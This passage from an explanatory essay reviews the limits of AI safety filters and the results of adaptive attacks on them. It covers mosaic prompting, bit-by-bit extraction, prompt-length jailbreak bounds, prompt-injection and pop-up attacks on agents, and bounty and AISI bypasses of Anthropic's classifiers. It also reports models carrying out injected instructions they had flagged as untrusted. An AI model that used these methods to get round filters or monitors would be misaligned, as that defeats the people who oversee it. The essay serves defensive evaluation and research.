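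The theorems show only that a check that uses much less computation than the model, and has no access to its workings, cannot guarantee safety for every model. They do not show that building judgment into the model would succeed.

### Harmless pieces and secret codes

Three years earlier, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) had argued in *LLM Censorship* that filtering is a computer security problem that better machine learning would not solve. They described an attack called mosaic prompting, in which the user splits a harmful project into pieces that are harmless on their own, asks for each in a separate conversation and puts the answers together. A filter that judges one conversation at a time can block the pieces only by also refusing everyone who wants them for innocent reasons. The attackers who used Claude Code against about 30 organisations split up their work in much the same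 way.

The attack works only if the user knows how the pieces fit together. Glukhov and colleagues illustrate this with the alphabet. A model that may print single letters can supply every piece of any forbidden text, but a user who can put the letters in the right order doesn't need the model. The attack is most dangerous when the pieces are hard to produce but easy to assemble.

At the other extreme, a filter might permit only two answers. If the model follows instructions perfectly and nothing blocks the user's requests, the user can treat one answer as 0 and the other as 1, and extract a forbidden text one bit at a time. A text of 1,000 words has about 6,000 characters, so at eight bits per character, extracting it would take about 48,000 questions. The output filter couldn't prevent this, but a limit on the number of questions could. Glukhov and colleagues recommend similar measures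 from computer security, such as monitoring users and restricting what they can access.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove that a filter must permit everything or nothing if the model can put its answers into any reversible code and the filter has no information about which codes the user can undo. Under these conditions, any answer might be an encoded forbidden text, and the proof treats that possibility as enough reason to block it. A real filter can consider how likely that is, especially if it also reads the request. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem does not cover filters that read both the request and the answer.

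Their remaining argument starts from Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is acceptable. No filter can therefore sort all computer code correctly into harmful and harmless. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) generalise this in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. If a model can produce any text, a perfect filter for its output exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether any given text breaks the policy. Where no such algorithm exists, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes.

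A filter that misjudges infinitely many texts can still fail rarely, since those texts together might turn up once in a billion answers. Amer and colleagues stress that their proof puts no minimum on the average error and does not show that guardrails are ineffective. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) derives related limits from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which likewise shows that exceptions exist but not how common they are.

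Amer and colleagues also identify cases where perfect enforcement is possible. A monitor that can observe every action of a running program, and stop the program before the action takes place, can perfectly enforce a ban on a specified list of actions. Anderson's reference monitor worked on the same principle.

### Behaviour that training leaves behind

None of these results gives built-in safety much of an advantage, because a similar theorem applies to it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

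P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

P, the model's probability distribution over texts, is a mixture of a bad part, P₋, with weight α, and a good part, P₊. Refusal training makes α small but usually leaves it above zero. A prompt changes the weights. If the user writes sentences that are much more typical of P₋ than of P₊, the model's next sentence becomes more likely to come from P₋.

On average, each such sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the bad part by at least e^β, where β measures how different the two parts are. Since the odds grow exponentially, even a tiny α does not hold out for long. Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of

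(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/η) + ln 4)

sentences is enough to bring the model's expected behaviour within η of the bad part's, on a scale from −1 to 1. With β at 5, α at one in a million and η at 0.1, the formula gives about 3.5 sentences. Making the bad part another million times rarer adds fewer than three.

Other common safeguards also only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. A system prompt adds length roughly in proportion to its own. If the developer generates several answers and uses the best one, the extra length grows with the logarithm of the number of answers. In a conversation, the model's refusals push it back towards good behaviour, so the attacker has to write more in total. Better training also lengthens the required prompt, so a limit on prompt length could in principle keep a well-trained model safe.

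Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B, a chat model from Meta. They couldn't isolate the part of the model that produces bad behavior, so they trained a second copy to behave badly and used its sentences as the prompt. In the main experiment, on agreeableness, the original model began behaving badly after about three sentences, close to the prediction. A second experiment tested opposition to immigration. Both experiments concern a model's manner or the opinions it expresses, so they are weaker evidence about whether a model would give detailed help with a weapon.

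Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times higher in the chat model than in the version without safety training. They conjecture that this training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out with the right prompt.

This theorem counts against refusal training as much as Ball and colleagues' theorems count against filters. It does not apply if α is exactly zero, as it might be for a task the model has not learned. The proof also gives a reason to add a filter, because its prompts consist of openly bad sentences, which a filter has a fair chance of detecting.

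The table sets out what each theorem assumes.

| Theorem | Attacker | Filter or other safeguard | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Input filters** (Ball and colleagues) | Can set time-lock puzzles and needs no shared secret | Far cheaper to run than the model, with no access to its internals | Built to find and open hidden puzzles |
| **Input filters, with keys** (Ball and colleagues) | Has a secret key in common with the model, or uses its public key | May be more powerful than the model but lacks the secret key | Built to decrypt hidden requests |
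| **Output filters** (Ball and colleagues) | The model itself, with harm that appears later | May be more powerful than the model but can't open the puzzle | Built to hide puzzles in its answers |
| **Split requests** (Glukhov and colleagues) | Knows how the pieces fit together | Judges each conversation separately | Supplies each harmless piece |
| **Coded answers** (Glukhov and colleagues) | May be able to undo any code | Reads only the answer | Can apply any reversible code |
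| **Perfect filters** (Amer and colleagues) | None needed | Any program, enforcing a policy that no algorithm can decide | Can produce any text |
| **Trained behaviour** (Wolf and colleagues) | Can write a long enough prompt in the style of the bad behaviour | Refusal training or a system prompt, with no separate filter | Keeps some chance of behaving badly |

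## Experiments with attackers who adapt to the defence

Experiments can measure how hard it is to get past the defences on ordinary models, which the theorems on filters don't show, but the result depends heavily on the attacker used. A static test runs a fixed list of known attacks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or tunes the method against the particular defence. Many defences that stop nearly everything in a static test fail almost completely against an adaptive attack.

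### Why static tests flatter a defence

If developers train a defence on attacks similar to those on a fixed test list, a low attack success rate may show only that the defence recognises familiar wording. A real attacker who sees one wording fail will try another.

In the early 2010s, researchers found that tiny changes to a picture, often invisible to people, could make an image classifier (a program that labels pictures) mislabel it. Many defences followed, some published at leading conferences, but variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that tests of language-model defences are now less demanding than tests of image defences were a decade ago.

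This is partly because text is harder to attack automatically than images. A program can brighten a pixel slightly and calculate whether that helped, but it can't make a similarly small change to a word. GCG, a well-known attack that uses a model's internal calculations, takes 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to find an effective string of only 20 tokens. Researchers testing a new defence have tended to run a standard attack briefly or reuse old prompts.

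### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences from four families. Three add instructions to the prompt, for example by marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request after it. Three train the model on examples of attacks, and four are filters. The last two rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. One of these, MELON, runs an agent a second time without the user's request. If the agent takes the same actions again, the instruction to take them must have come from the material it was reading.

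All four kinds of attacker proposed an attack, scored the result, kept the most promising attempts and tried again. The gradient attacker used the model's internal calculations to choose better wording. The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model that the researchers trained by rewarding it for success. In the search attack, a language model rewrote earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. The researchers picked the attackers they thought most likely to succeed against each defence, so not every attacker faced every defence.

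The table gives attack success rates for the automated attackers.

| Family | Defences | Static test | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Instructions in the prompt** | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | As low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, 98% for RPO |
| **Training** | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 2% for MetaSecAlign | 96% for MetaSecAlign, 100% for Circuit Breakers and StruQ |
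| **Filters** | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 0% for PIGuard, 15 to 28% for the others | 71% for PIGuard, 90 to 94% for the others |
| **Hidden checks** | Data Sentinel, MELON | 23% for MELON | 95% for MELON, and Data Sentinel failed in every case |

The filter results are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the MELON results are for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The rows are not directly comparable, because the researchers mostly kept the benchmark that each defence's developers had used. For most of the prompt injection defences this was AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which an attacker tries to make an agent do something like send an email. The researchers tested RPO and Circuit Breakers with requests for harmful content. The attacker only had to make the model print a chosen word to defeat StruQ.

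The static test was almost useless for comparing the defences. On OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, with or without a defence, while the search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios on the bare model and in 47 to 81% with a defence. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting reduced the fixed attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%. The 1% in the table is for Spotlighting combined with MetaSecAlign, another defence that already resisted the fixed attack, so Spotlighting does not explain the low rate.

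As a group, people were more successful than the automated search attack. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search attack succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. Only three participants tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attack.

The collective 100% success rate shows that a bypass exists and that a few hundred motivated people will find it, but it doesn't mean that most attempts work. In one challenge, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4% succeeded with MELON on, a difference that would matter to a company. PromptGuard made no such improvement. On four of the six models in its challenge, submissions succeeded clearly more often with the filter than without it, perhaps because participants had already practised on the undefended version.

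### Trained defences failed too

The three defences trained into the model did no better than the four filters. This is some evidence against the view that safety inside a model is harder to bypass than safety added around it. MetaSecAlign changes the model's weights, yet the search attack succeeded against it about as often as against a reminder in the prompt.

Nasr and colleagues attribute the failure to training on attacks that the developers had prepared in advance. The same approach had failed for image classifiers. Image classifiers became meaningfully more robust when a program continually generated new attacks against them during training. Like the filters, the trained defences rely on a learned judgement, so an attacker can look for texts that they misjudge.

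The researchers left out agent designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted material, because the attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the scenarios. These designs suit fewer tasks, so they are not a general solution. But they were the only approach the researchers considered pointless to attack in this way, which suggests that structural defences are harder to bypass with such attacks.

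### The attackers' advantages

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, and they deliberately didn't limit the attackers' computing power. The search attack could see how confident a filter was that an attempt was hostile, whereas most users of a commercial chatbot would see only a refusal. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the methods section of the paper describing the defence.

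The attacks often took few queries. Where the search attack succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it needed a median of 14 queries to get past Spotlighting and 46 to get past PIGuard. Account bans might stop a user who triggers a filter 45 times, but not an attacker who tests a prompt injection on a private copy of the agent before using it on another person's agent.

PIGuard did better, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% with no defence to 39%. A filter that blocks this much legitimate work will stop some attacks too, and it isn't clear how much protection would remain if the developers reduced the false alarms to a practical level.

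The researchers mostly tested one defence at a time, though they report that their attacks also got past several filters combined. Their sample doesn't include the filters that Anthropic built for its own products with a much larger budget. They consider filters a "useful—but limited" part of a broader defence because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. That seems right, although unsophisticated attacks aren't always easy to detect. Many of the successful injections looked like routine office notices, and the attackers in Talos's logs similarly relied on plausible lies.

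### Ten attempts at a layered defence

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tests a combination of several defences on two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The combined defence marks the user's message as data and adds a reminder of the model's safety obligations. The model then rereads its answer in a separate context, and if it judges the answer harmful, the defence replaces it with a refusal.

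The attacker was another small model. For each of 300 harmful requests, it wrote a prompt, read the reply and revised the prompt, up to ten times. The table shows the share of requests on which it got a harmful answer, compared with a single try using a fixed prompt.

| Defence | Qwen, fixed prompt | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed prompt | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
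| **Safety reminder** | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| **Spotlighting** | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| **Layered** | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The layered defence helped on both models, but it still failed on Qwen. On Llama, Spotlighting did as well as the safety reminder in the static test, but it was about twice as easy to defeat when attackers adapted.

Most of the increase came from trying again, and little from reading the replies. In a smaller test of 100 requests on Qwen, the attacker broke the layered defence on 48 when it could read the replies and on 41 when it couldn't. As with Claude Opus 4.6, repeated tries helped the attacker less than independent tries would have. With a 9.7% chance each time, ten independent tries would have succeeded on 64% of requests, but the attacker succeeded on 45%.

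Adding a second set of instructions to the prompt helped little, because the two prompting defences tended to fail together. On Qwen, 73% of the requests that got past Spotlighting also got past the safety reminder. The check on the answer failed for different reasons, since it no longer had the attacker's text in front of it, and it accounted for most of the improvement over a single layer. It depended on the model's ability to recognise its own harmful answers, which may explain why the defence held up better on Llama.

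An earlier version of the defence shows how one layer can undermine the others. Bayoumi and colleagues had used a classifier to decide which prompts needed protection, so that harmless users would not be affected. It classed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks on that version. They removed the classifier, so the protection now applies to every prompt. On harmless questions written to resemble harmful ones, the false refusal rate rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama, though ordinary users would see fewer refusals than this.

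Adaptive testing did not require a large laboratory. Attacking one request took about four minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

### Web agents and deceptive pop-ups

Attackers can also target agents that browse the web, because these agents act on what they see on a page. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) copied pages from ten real websites and added pop-ups that looked like ordinary notices. Each pop-up had a button leading to a harmful destination that appeared in the page's code but not on the screen. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action, such as typing login details into the attacker's page or downloading a file.

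The researchers tested 10 defence configurations for agents that work from screenshots and 11 for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links. Some defences inspected the page, some compared each action with the user's task, and some added warnings to the prompt. The attacker knew how the defence worked and had up to ten rounds to revise the pop-up. On average, the attacks succeeded about 92% of the time against both kinds of agent.

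Poor judgement is only part of the explanation, because a defence that receives only the screenshot cannot determine where the button leads. A careful person might click on it too. Giving the defence the button's destination, or refusing downloads from unknown sites, would address that problem more directly than a better screenshot classifier would.

Successful pop-ups also worked on other agents without changes, but attacks don't always transfer so well. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found that injections optimised on small open-weight models did not work on GPT-5. An attacker who can't test attacks on the target or a similar system is therefore at a disadvantage, though testing on a commercial product may require only a subscription.

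### Reading the model's internal signals

The cryptographic theorem about low-compute input filters doesn't cover filters that read a model's activations, but these can still be bypassed in practice. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that use internal signals against an attacker with full access to both the model and the detector. The detectors caught between 0% and 28% of the adaptive jailbreaks on Llama 2 7B, and none on Vicuna 7B, another small model.

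The researchers argue that these detectors check the model at only one point, such as the activations in one late layer, so an attacker can make that layer look harmless and leave the others unchanged. Their own detector checks at every layer whether the prompt is still close to known harmless prompts. It caught 76% of adaptive attacks on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna, while wrongly flagging about 5% of harmless prompts.

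This is one of the better results against an attacker with full access, who is much stronger than anyone using a hosted chatbot. However, the detector's designers also designed the attacks on it. Most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked good in their own developers' tests.

### Training against an attacker that adapts

Experience with image classifiers suggests that developers should train a model against an attacker that keeps inventing new attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that this can fail if the attacker becomes repetitive. The first attacking model in the study settled on two kinds of injection. Training the defended model on these raised the success rate of one family of attacks it hadn't seen, from 25.7% to 30.7%.

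The researchers then rewarded the attacker for finding new strategies. They also trained the defended model to check, before each action, whether the action followed from the user's request, which the attacker can't rewrite. The search attack succeeded in 50.0% of cases against a model trained only on fixed attacks. Training on the attacker's varied examples reduced this to 17.5%, and the full method, called RETA, reduced it to 7.5%. Across six kinds of adaptive attack, attacks on RETA succeeded 2.9% of the time on average with one small model and 3.8% with another, with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks.

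So a trained defence can hold against some adaptive attackers, but these attackers were probably weaker than the ones Nasr and colleagues used. In these tests, their average success rates were only 32.1% and 14.2% against the undefended models, and 12.5% or less against MetaSecAlign. The adaptive tests also covered only 40 cases per model, so the 7.5% represents three successes and is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%. In some of the failures, the model correctly described the injected instruction as untrusted and then carried it out anyway.

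A weak attacker can make any defence look good. *RAISED* (2026) introduced another trained defence and tested it with an adaptive attack, but in most configurations the attack never came close enough to success to learn anything. The paper concludes that a failed attack of this kind is "not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claims only that the defence resists static attacks.

### Stronger models as attackers

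The large developers now train against automated attackers on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models and then used to harden GPT-5.6. OpenAI calls the hardened model highly robust, but repeated attempts still sometimes succeeded in Gray Swan's test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. Participants broke every model, but only 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. By autumn 2026, attacks saved from this competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. That is a real improvement, but replaying saved attacks is a static test, in which attackers can't adapt to the newer models.

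*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tested a new adaptive attacker. In each of 100 scenarios, 16 AI agents in eight teams shared notes and their best attempts, with up to 320 queries between them. They succeeded if they made the target model take a specific action unrelated to the user's request. When Google's strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the attacker, another copy of Argon resisted in 66% of scenarios. The other six target models, three older Gemini models and three Chinese open-weight ones, resisted in only 1 to 10%.

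These results support safety inside the model, because all the Gemini models ran without external protections. Against the same attacker, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted in 1% of scenarios and Argon in 66%. The results also show how quickly a test can become outdated. Over the first 150 queries, Argon resisted every attack by weaker Gemini models, but its resistance fell to 87% when the attacker was also Argon. A developer who had tested only with the weaker attackers could have concluded that the problem was solved.

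The injected actions were mostly harmless in themselves, and a model might resist more if the attacker's goal were obviously malicious. In a separate test, the researchers used malicious goals in 80 AgentDojo scenarios and left Google's external defences on. A weaker attacker with 25 queries succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in six of them. The attacker, the number of queries and the goals all differed from the main experiment, so the low figure can't be attributed to the external defences alone.

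### Rules that held better

One added defence held completely in a large adaptive test. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to attack nine defence configurations over hundreds of rounds, trying to extract secrets that the developers had placed in the target model's instructions. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary application code, which examined each response before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

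This check was external, but the task suited it unusually well because the developers knew in advance exactly what had to stay secret. No check this precise exists for weapon instructions, which can take countless forms. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a less complete success for DRIFT, a defence that uses rules to restrict what an agent may do. Adaptive attacks more than doubled attackers' success rate on all three models tested, but only to between 1.5% and 9.0%.

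## The strongest filters under attack: Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic builds filters called Constitutional Classifiers to keep its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and has used them on its most capable models since May 2025. If any filters can withstand persistent attackers, these should, but Nasr and colleagues did not attack them. Anthropic has offered hundreds of people money to defeat the filters and published the results, including several cases in which the filters failed.

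### How Anthropic builds the filters

Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a written list of what the filter should allow and block. For example, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) lists explaining high-school chemistry as allowed and purifying restricted chemicals as forbidden. The allowed list is meant to limit false refusals, since a filter trained only on forbidden topics might flag any mention of a chemical.

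A language model without refusal training then writes requests and answers in every category. Other programs translate and reword this text or recast it in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model invents new attacks. Anthropic trains the classifiers, which are also language models, on all of this generated text and on harmless conversations. To cover a new subject or kind of attack, Anthropic edits the rules and generates more examples, without retraining the main model.

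The first version had separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. The output classifier had to work while the reply was appearing on the user's screen. After each token t, it estimated the probability p_t that the complete reply would turn out to be harmful, and it stopped the reply as soon as an estimate passed a set threshold. One high estimate was enough, so during training Anthropic gradually switched from scoring the classifier on each p_t to scoring it on the highest estimate so far,

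max(p₁, p₂, …, p_t).

This taught the classifier to give a high estimate only when it was confident, because it could not take back a decision to stop.

### The first version and its testers

Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a single strategy that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on this, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic usually says "over 3,000" hours. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

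None of the 113 reports submitted answered all ten questions. By a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report answered more than five questions, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports.

Sharma and colleagues use that participant's results to estimate how much the filters would hinder someone making a weapon. If a project has N steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each, the chance of getting all of them is 0.6^N, or about 0.6% for ten steps. They call this model illustrative, and it probably overstates the protection because it treats the steps as independent and gives the attacker no second try. Someone with six of the ten answers might also find the other four elsewhere.

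A bigger problem is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. That rate is too high for a commercial chatbot, so the result shows only that a very strict filter can resist a few thousand hours of attack.

Anthropic then built a more practical version to block help with chemical weapons and tested it on automatically generated jailbreaks. These succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with the filters, according to Anthropic's announcement of the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. The filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

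The two sets of results come from different systems. People attacked the strict prototype for thousands of hours, while the practical version had faced only a static test. That test was demanding and included kinds of attack missing from the practical version's training.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts with different protections in place. The prompts succeeded 16% of the time against a model with no refusal training and 14% against one with it. Adding the input filter cut this to 2%, and adding both filters cut it to 0.5%. This is direct evidence against the idea that protection inside a model always holds better, because here the added filters did nearly all the work. The strictness of the prototype explains some of it, but a later version that refused only 1.74% of ordinary traffic did even better on the same prompts. (Nobody had designed those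 prompts to beat the later version.)

### The public challenge

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic ran a public website where anyone could try to get past filters for chemical weapons content. Participants had to get a detailed answer to each of eight questions before moving on to the next. Together they spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 conversations with the model. Of the participants, 339 passed the first question and four passed the eighth.

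Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had something close to one. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

The filters therefore failed in the sense that a motivated crowd found a bypass within a week, but this took roughly 925 hours of collective effort for each person who finished. The rules helped the attackers, who learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough. Someone making a real weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also did not update the filters during the challenge, though it would expect to do so in practice. But the participants had only a week, and a government or a well-funded group could keep going for much longer.

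### Judging the reply together with the request

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two general weaknesses found in further testing. Some attackers scattered the parts of a request through harmless material and had the model put them together, so the input filter never received the request in one piece. Others got the model to disguise its answer, which the output filter couldn't always recognise because it was not given the message that explained the disguise.

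Anthropic's solution was an "exchange classifier", which monitors the reply in the context of the user's message. It needed no new training method, because the existing input classifier worked well when the researchers gave it the reply too. But it was larger than the old output classifier, so the filters together cost about 50% more to run.

To compare the designs, Anthropic again paid people to attack them. It counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack got answers to more than five of eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the old design (one per 53,500) and 2 in 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier (one per 113,000). Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took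 100 hours to find.

The improvement is probably real, but 13 and 2 are small numbers. If the two designs had been equally hard to break, chance would have left the exchange classifier with two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. The evidence is stronger with the two later designs included. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and chance would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. The campaigns also differed in their questions and rewards, and later participants got more help from Anthropic, including sample questions with the grading criteria. The extra help should have made the newer systems easier to beat.

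### Screening in two stages

The next design reduced computation by using a small classifier to screen everything and a larger one to examine whatever the small one flagged. The larger classifier makes the final decision, so a false alarm from the small one only adds some computation. The small classifier can therefore be set to flag more readily.

It cost about a third as much to run as the larger one and passed on about a tenth of the traffic. The two stages together therefore cost

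1/3 + 1/10 ≈ 0.43,

or 43% of what the larger classifier would cost if it read everything. With other improvements, the system cost less than a fifth as much as the exchange classifier. Attackers in the bounty programme found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, about the same rate as before, and none of these attacks matched an unprotected model's detail on all eight questions.

According to a footnote in the paper, however, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, although they needed "substantial effort and automated tools". A bounty programme tests a filter against people attracted by the reward, and better-equipped attackers can get further.

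### Probes on the model's activations

In the final design, the first stage is a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the main model's activations. The model has to compute these numbers anyway to write its reply. The probe multiplies each one by a weight learned in training, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

p_t = σ(w · a_t + b).

Here a_t stands for the activations at token t from every layer of the model, w for the weights and b for a constant. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

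Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the usual training method. They averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not stop a reply. They also gave most of the weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most suspicious, because the training examples are labelled harmful or harmless only as whole conversations. If two replies begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to something dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe's score for that paragraph towards 50%. The new weighting let the probe score the paragraph as harmless without a penalty.

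A probe takes very little compute because it reuses the model's own calculations. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model would take about 377,000 operations per token, around 21,000 times fewer than the roughly 8 billion needed by a separate filter with 4 billion parameters. Ball and colleagues' theorem about low-compute filters does not cover probes, because they reuse the model's calculations.

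In the finished system, the probe scores every conversation and passes about 5.5% of them to an exchange classifier. The system then combines the two scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe's and 45% to the classifier's. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on it and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. No attack got answers to all eight questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

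The table compares the four designs, with computing cost relative to the first.

| Design | Queries by attackers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries per vulnerability | Computing cost | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate input and output filters** | 695,000 | 13 | 53,500 | 100 | 0.073% |
| **Exchange classifier** | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| **Two stages** | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
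| **Two stages with a probe** | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic announced this system in January 2026 and said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for it. In February, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers and against OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5. The attack took months to develop. Against Anthropic's filters, it used about 660,000 queries and cost only about $330, but AISI's accounts were exempt from bans. Anthropic would probably have banned an ordinary account after so many blocked requests. AISI therefore recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many conversations, which a filter that judges each conversation separately can't do. Both companies have since added countermeasures.

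### Neither outside nor inside

A probe has features of both external and built-in protection. Anthropic can retrain it, adjust its threshold or turn it off without changing the main model, as it can with any filter. But a probe works only on the model whose activations it was trained on, and only someone who runs that model can install one, so a regulator or a business customer could put an ordinary filter around Claude but not a probe.

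A probe still depends on a learned judgement, so attackers can try to mislead it. Anthropic argues that this is harder than fooling an ordinary filter because attackers have less control over a model's internal activity than over its output. The argument is plausible for a hosted model, whose users can't inspect that activity, but less convincing when attackers have full access to the model. Such attackers got past most of the similar detectors that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested.

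The stronger argument for probes is that they make different mistakes from external classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues replayed about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. A probe combined with a small external classifier let fewer attacks through than either did alone, and fewer than two external classifiers combined. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores were with each other, although all of them had been trained on much the same examples. This independence makes extra layers worthwhile, and Anthropic got it by combining internal and external checks rather than choosing between them.

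Another recent safeguard is equally hard to classify. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation for misuse right after it replies. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Fable 5, Claude flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The assessment helps to find abusive accounts but comes too late to block the reply. It may also repeat mistakes Claude made in the reply, because the attacker's text is still in the conversation. Bayoumi and colleagues avoided this in their layered defence by having the model reread its answer in a separate context.

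### The price for ordinary users

Attackers needed 198,000 attempts to break the final system once, yet it refuses few queries and needs little extra computation. It refused one in 2,000 real queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, and Anthropic estimates that it uses about 1% as much computation as the model itself.

Anthropic's claim of an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from the original system's 0.38% to 0.05%, exaggerates the progress. The 0.38% came from a small sample, and when Cunningham and colleagues ran the old design, it refused 0.073% of traffic. Measured against that, the drop is about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. The savings in computing are much more impressive than the drop in refusals.

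An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users are refused most. Most people never ask a chatbot about pathogens or toxic chemicals. If 1% of queries were about biology or chemistry and all the refusals fell on them, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that the filters refused 5% of those queries. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals for chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

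Anthropic also chooses the threshold, and it set a stricter one for Fable 5. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters blocked nearly all biology questions when the model came out in June 2026. In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution and cut these blocks by about 85%. It had apparently decided that a more dangerous model justified a false refusal rate far above 0.05%, at least until the filters could distinguish harmful questions from harmless ones more precisely.

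### Weaker answers from a jailbroken model

An attacker who gets past a filter may not get the model's full ability. Complicated jailbreaks make the model decode disguised text or keep up a pretence while it answers, which can lower the quality of its answers. Researchers call this loss the "jailbreak tax".

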